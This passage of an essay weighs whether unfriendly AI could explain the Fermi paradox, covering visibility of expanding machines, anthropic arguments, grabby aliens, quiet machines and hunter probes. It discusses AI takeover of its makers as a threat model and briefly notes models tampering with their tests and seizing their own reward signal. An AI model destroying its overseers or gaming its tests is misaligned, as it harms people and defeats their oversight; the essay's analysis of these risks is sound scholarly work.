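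People who feared AI did not dispute this. A commenter under the LessWrong post, evidently from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, wrote that its members had always thought unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain. Another asked whether anyone had ever claimed the opposite, which would require every robot civilization to decide independently to stay at home. The only examples readers could find of that claim were an article by the futurist George Dvorsky and an entry in Wikipedia's list of explanations. Many of the people most afraid of AI had therefore already rejected the idea that Garrett took up in 2024.

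### What there would be to see

However efficiently a machine uses energy, nearly all of it ends up as heat that the machine has to get rid of. If machines surrounded a star with solar collectors, the star would look dimmer and the collectors would glow in infrared. If they did this throughout a galaxy, the whole galaxy would look dimmer and glow in infrared too. A survey called G-HAT searched about 100,000 galaxies for this glow using NASA's WISE telescope. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes that the survey found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilization. In our own solar system, the Moon and the asteroids contain plenty of useful metal, and nobody appears to have mined them.

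This could happen even if the makers were not ambitious. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that advanced species tend to give up worldly gain, as monks do. A carelessly designed superintelligence would still tend to expand, because resources help with almost any goal. Olson concludes that such accidents might be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

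The gaps between galaxies may not stop machines either. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) discusses a paper by the astronomer David Kipping, who starts from an old estimate that self-copying probes could fill a galaxy within 650,000 years. He asks why they have not gone on to fill other galaxies. A machine might survive a journey of millions of years that no living crew could. If so, the expanding machines are missing from a great many galaxies, not just ours.

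### How much an empty sky tells us

Suppose *n* civilizations reached our stage early enough for us to see what became of them, and each had a chance *q* of producing a visible, expanding machine civilization. If their fates are independent, the chance that we see no such machine civilization is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each civilization produces visible machines | Empty sky with 10 civilizations | With 100 | With 1,000 |
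|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |

If there were a thousand civilizations, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing machines that expand, the chance of an empty sky would be about 1 in 23,000. With ten civilizations, an empty sky would be normal. The silence is therefore evidence against the combination of many civilizations and machines that expand, but we can't tell from it which of the two to give up. In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, his own website's version of the LessWrong post, Lewis (2015) argues that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect AI to be the main danger. Anyone confident that AI is the main danger should therefore think that most of the filter is behind us.

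Some people find this reassuring. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations like ours before machines that consume resources without limit can spread. It concludes that we have no good reason to worry about the usual AI disaster but many reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

That comfort depends on an assumption about what happens when AI goes well. Let *d* be the chance that AI destroys its makers, *e* the chance that the machines then expand, and *s* the chance that makers who keep control expand with the help of their machines. Then

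*q* = *d* × *e* + (1 − *d*) × *s*

If *e* and *s* are equal, *d* drops out of the equation, and the sky would look the same whether AI killed 1 percent of civilizations or 90 percent. The values of *e* and *s* may well be roughly equal, since an obedient superintelligence could also build probes, and its owners might want it to.

The comforting view is strongest if only hostile machines ever expand. Under that assumption, someone might think it equally likely that AI usually kills its makers and spreads, or that it never does. Separately, they might think it equally likely that there are a thousand other civilizations within view, or none. An empty sky rules out one of the four combinations, many civilizations with deadly AI. The other three remain equally likely, so the probability of deadly AI falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. If the same person had been 90 percent sure that there were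 no other civilizations within view, it would fall only to 47 percent.

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a 2014 LessWrong post, uses the objection to argue that if AI is easy to build, the filter must be behind us. AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before anyone builds it. AI looks a good deal easier to build than it did in 2014, which on this argument is a reason to worry less about every danger except AI. One commenter replied that something else might kill civilizations just before they build AI. Another thought this unlikely because different civilizations would develop technologies in different orders.

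### Counting ourselves as evidence

Grace also drew a stronger and more disputed conclusion from anthropic reasoning, which means drawing inferences from the fact that we exist and find ourselves where we do. She relied on the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it predicts. For example, if a god tosses a coin to decide whether to create one person or a thousand, and you wake up in the resulting world, then by SIA the odds are a thousand to one that the god created a thousand people.

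In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) applied this to the Great Filter. In the invented example of early and late filters, the early filter left one civilization at humanity's stage and the late filter left a million. Under SIA, someone who had thought the two filters equally likely should favor the late filter by a million to one. Humanity would then have about one chance in ten million of spreading through space.

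Another of Grace's posts, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, combines this with the visibility objection. If a superintelligence is about to spread from Earth across much of the reachable universe, no civilization near enough to have reached us can have been at our stage before. That leaves only one civilization at our stage, which makes a spreading AI much less likely under SIA. Peaceful colonization becomes less likely for the same reason. Among disasters, SIA favours those that leave nothing behind.

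An alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. The doomsday argument works this way. Here the result depends on whether the class includes machines. If it does, a superintelligence that filled space with machine minds would make you extremely early among observers, so you should not expect one. If the class excludes machines, a superintelligence that ended humanity soon would make your place among humans fairly typical, so you should expect one. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose the class.

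Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces the abstract of Grace's thesis, which compared three such principles. She called them contentious and wrote that at most one could be correct. All three implied that human extinction was a greater risk than people had thought, though SSA gave different results for some parameter choices.

Even people who work on the question keep changing their minds. *SIA won't doom you* withdraws its author's earlier support for Grace's argument, on the grounds that every argument about the filter depends on time and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. For example, a civilization that arose soon after the first stars would learn very little from an empty sky. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* originally objected to the argument, but now opens with a note withdrawing that objection.

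A bigger problem is that SIA favours large populations of any kind. Bostrom pointed out that a philosopher who accepted it could conclude, without any experiment, that the universe almost certainly contains a trillion times more observers than a rival theory predicts. SIA also favours the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Suppose there is one chance in a million that simulated people in our position outnumber real ones by a billion to one. SIA multiplies the odds of this by a billion, making it a thousand times as likely as the alternative. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses this against Grace's conclusion. If we are probably simulated, the number of real civilizations at our stage is much weaker evidence about what will happen to us. Anthropic reasoning may eventually help to locate the filter, but for now it seems a poor reason to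 feel safer or less safe about AI.

### Too fast to see coming

The visibility objection depends on our having time to see the machines before they reach us. If they travel almost as fast as light, the light from their starting point would reach us only a little before they did.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of the speed of light | Warning from 100,000 light years away | From 100 million light years away |
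|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 years | 900 million years |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 100 million years |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 11 million years |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 100,000 years |

At the highest speed in the table, a machine civilization that started on the far side of our galaxy could be visible from Earth for only a century before it arrived. Few civilizations would be looking during such a short period, so nearly all would either see an empty sky or no longer exist. Since we still exist, we would expect to see an empty sky.

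Reaching that speed is hard, and slowing down from it is probably harder. A probe at 99.9 percent of the speed of light carries about 400,000 times as much kinetic energy as the same probe at 1 percent. Commenters under the LessWrong post pointed out that particle accelerators already push single particles much closer to the speed of light, but nobody had a convincing way to stop a probe at its destination or keep interstellar dust from destroying it on the way. The machines would also have to keep their stops short, because spending a few thousand years building at each one would let light get much further ahead of them.

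Speed also doesn't explain why the machines have not already arrived, since some planets are much older than the Earth. The usual reply is that we could only exist somewhere the machines have not reached. But then most civilizations that see an empty sky should arise early, while unoccupied space remains, and the universe is already nearly 14 billion years old. A critic of *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* adds that, without faster-than-light travel, some civilizations would still see another's machines coming even if disaster were inevitable. High speed makes such sightings rare but doesn't rule them out.

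Hanson and three colleagues built a fuller model of this kind in "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021). If intelligent life has to complete six hard steps, doubling the time available makes success about 64 times as likely, so most intelligent life should appear very late, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. By that standard humanity is strangely early. The paper explains this with a deadline. "Loud" civilizations, which Hanson also calls grabby aliens, expand quickly, change whatever they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there, so any civilization that evolves naturally has to appear before the space runs out.

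Hanson and his colleagues estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and that we might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they move fast and start far apart. In this model each loud civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so an average galaxy is very unlikely to produce one.

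The model works equally well whether the expanding civilizations are machines that killed their makers or makers who are still in charge. It gives little support to the idea that our galaxy has been full of civilizations that AI destroyed. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have been active in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. The main doubt about the model is whether small stars can support complex life. If they cannot, humanity may not be early, and there is less reason to look for a deadline.

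### Machines that keep quiet

The machines might survive but lack ambition. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that our kind of intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, that natural selection will not drive what comes after humans, which therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Steven Pinker says much the same about AI on Earth.

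The Russian astrophysicist Sergey Popov reached a similar conclusion in 2026. He expects civilizations to become too complicated for their members to manage, leading them to hand more and more big decisions to AI. If people want to colonize the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI might see no point in it.

A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* pointed out that rulers in the last century were far richer than the pharaohs and had much better machinery, but none of them built a tomb to compare with the pyramids. People can lose interest in a project by the time it becomes easy, and machines might too.

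In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts Popov's point about prestige but thinks a rational machine would still want backups, because a war, a fault or an exploding star could destroy everything it has in one place. He says it should send probes if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of such a catastrophe, *V* is the value of what would be lost, and *c* is the cost of the programme. He argues that *c* is tiny, since a 10-kilogram probe needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach 1 percent of the speed of light, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the 10,000 or so star systems that he counts within 100 light years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million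 years.

Ivliev expects these outposts to be small, mostly dormant and very hard to see from a distance, but he doesn't use this to reconcile expanding machines with an empty sky. He argues that if old machine civilizations had been common, some of their probes should be in the Solar System. There is no clear evidence of any, so he concludes that probably no such civilization arose close enough to reach us. Nobody has searched the Moon, the asteroids and the more stable orbits very thoroughly, so a search could still show that this part of his argument is wrong.

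His inequality leaves out machines that do not aim to last. Another commenter on the 2014 post suggested that people who try and fail to build a safe AI might well give it a goal limited to their own planet. Such a machine could kill everyone and then have no reason to leave. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* discussed an AI told to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It wires up everyone's brains, finds a way to blow up the Sun, and shuts down with its task complete. The reply was that a machine trying to be as certain as possible of success would first send out probes, in case the Sun had somehow survived or aliens came along to repair it. Whether such a machine spreads beyond its planet therefore depends largely on whether it can judge that it has done enough.

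Even if most machines can be satisfied, the ones that cannot would matter more. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 machine civilizations stay in their home systems, and the last one spreads to 100 billion stars. Nearly every star system with machines then belongs to the civilization that spread. This is a kind of selection, though it doesn't require the machines that stay home to struggle for survival. A machine might be able to stop its own copies from changing, but it can't control what somebody builds on the other side of the galaxy. Quiet machines can therefore explain the silence only if nearly all machine civilizations lack ambition.

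### Machines that do not last

The machines might kill their makers and then fail too, by fighting one another, running out of spare parts, or taking control of their own reward signal and losing interest in everything else. But they would have to fail before sending out their first working probes, since the probes could carry on without them. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from being able to run industry in space without regular help from Earth. If other civilizations are similar and superintelligence comes first, the machines would have perhaps a century or two to fail.

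These machines would also have to fail almost every time. With a thousand civilizations, the chance of an empty sky exceeds 50% only if each civilization has less than about a one in 1,400 chance of producing machines that survive this stage and spread. With a million civilizations, the limit is about one in 1.4 million. It would be odd for machines that had just outwitted their makers to fail so reliably.

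A machine that takes control of its own reward is a more interesting possibility than a war, because many designs could share the same flaw. Laboratories already see models tamper with their tests. But a machine that wanted to keep its reward at the maximum forever would want energy and defences to protect it. It would reliably stay where it was only if it also stopped caring about the future.

### Hunters

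David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, considered a nastier possibility in "The Great Silence" (1983). A civilization might release self-copying probes that home in on radio signals and destroy whoever is sending them. If this happened even once, long ago, the probes would spread, and every later civilization would die soon after it discovered radio. Brin noted that this scenario fits the silence and doesn't require life to be rare or interstellar travel to be impractical.

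The economist Wim Naudé argues in "Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence: The Final Existential Risk?" (2023) that people have neglected the possibility that an alien AI threatens humanity.

This explanation avoids the biggest difficulty in Garrett's because it doesn't require every civilization to make the same fatal mistake. One civilization's mistake is enough to kill all the others. But the danger then comes from other civilizations' machines, so we can't infer anything from it about the ones we are building. Making our own AI safe would not help much against a hunting machine that was already on its way.

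Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against hunters. We have been sending out strong radio and radar signals since about 1940. A hunter travelling at nearly the speed of light would have had time to detect them and reach us from up to about 43 light years away, a region with more than a thousand stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could have come from only about 8 light years away, a region with a handful of stars. Our survival therefore rules out little more than fast hunters in our immediate neighbourhood.

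The Earth's atmosphere is stronger evidence. It has contained plenty of oxygen for more than two billion years, and a good telescope could detect that from many light years away. A hunter that wanted to prevent rivals could have sterilized the planet long before anyone on it built a transmitter. Hunters might instead spare life until it becomes dangerous, and a LessWrong commenter imagined them waiting deep in the crust of every planet, including ours. That version is a bad explanation because nothing we could observe from the surface would count against it.

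Civilizations might also hide because they fear hunters, even if no hunters exist. In a game proposed in the same discussion, 100 people sit in separate rooms. One of them is the strongest, but nobody knows who. Each chooses to expand or to hide. If the strongest expands, that player wins a large prize and the rest get nothing. If the strongest hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. When all the others hide, a player who expands has a 1 percent chance of the large prize, while a player who hides is certain to get a small one. Hiding is therefore better as long as the large prize is worth less than 100 small ones.

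A cautious civilization might well see things that way. But a machine that valued every star equally would expand, because it would be comparing one star system with 100 billion. Not sending deliberate messages into space is a sensible and easy precaution, but it would not hide the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

### Whether there was a paradox at all

All these explanations assume that other civilizations ought to exist. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord denied this in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018). People usually apply the Drake equation by multiplying single estimates of each term, as Garrett does. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that this hides how little we know, because it treats even an estimate that might be a million times too high as settled.

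"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose a civilization arises around a star only if nine conditions are met, and each has a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each makes the chance per star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations and would almost certainly not be empty. Drawing each probability at random from its range, and repeating this for many simulated galaxies, still gives an average of 100 civilizations, but about 21 percent of the galaxies are empty. A few very crowded galaxies keep the average high.

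They used much wider ranges for the real calculation. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* lists most of the ranges from their second simulation, and each power of ten within a range was equally likely.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
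| Share of intelligent species that can communicate between stars | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they remain detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain term. Some published estimates of how readily it happens differ by around 200 orders of magnitude, so Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave this term a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A separate simulation that used only other researchers' published values still gave about a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. After they accounted for our failure to detect other civilizations, their two methods put the probability that we are alone between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe.

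Those figures depend on how much weight one gives to very low estimates of the probability that life begins. Alex De Visscher left most of these estimates out of his main simulations because nobody can test a theory that needs a universe far larger than the part we can see. In his basic scenario, artificial intelligence dominated the Milky Way 48 percent of the time, and the galaxy was empty 36 percent of the time. When he made life much less likely to begin, the galaxy was empty 95 percent of the time and dominated by artificial intelligence only 3.5 percent of the time. The calculation mostly reflects how little we know about biology, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord intended.

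It also limits how much anyone can learn about AI from the silence. If there is a 30 percent chance that nobody else ever arose in the galaxy, there is at least a 30 percent chance of seeing nothing there, whatever AI usually does. A theory like Garrett's can at most make the silence certain, which is little more than three times that probability. Someone who gave his theory a 1 percent chance beforehand should therefore raise it to about 3 percent at most. Similarly, someone who gave even odds that AI usually replaces its makers and spreads through space should lower that to no less than about 23 percent on seeing a galaxy that looks empty.

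Anyone who accepts SIA has to reason differently, because SIA counts heavily against the possibility that we are alone. For everyone else, the 30 percent depends on biology and could change. If we found independent life on Mars, as Bostrom hoped we would not, an empty galaxy would be much more surprising, and the silence would be stronger evidence against machines that spread.
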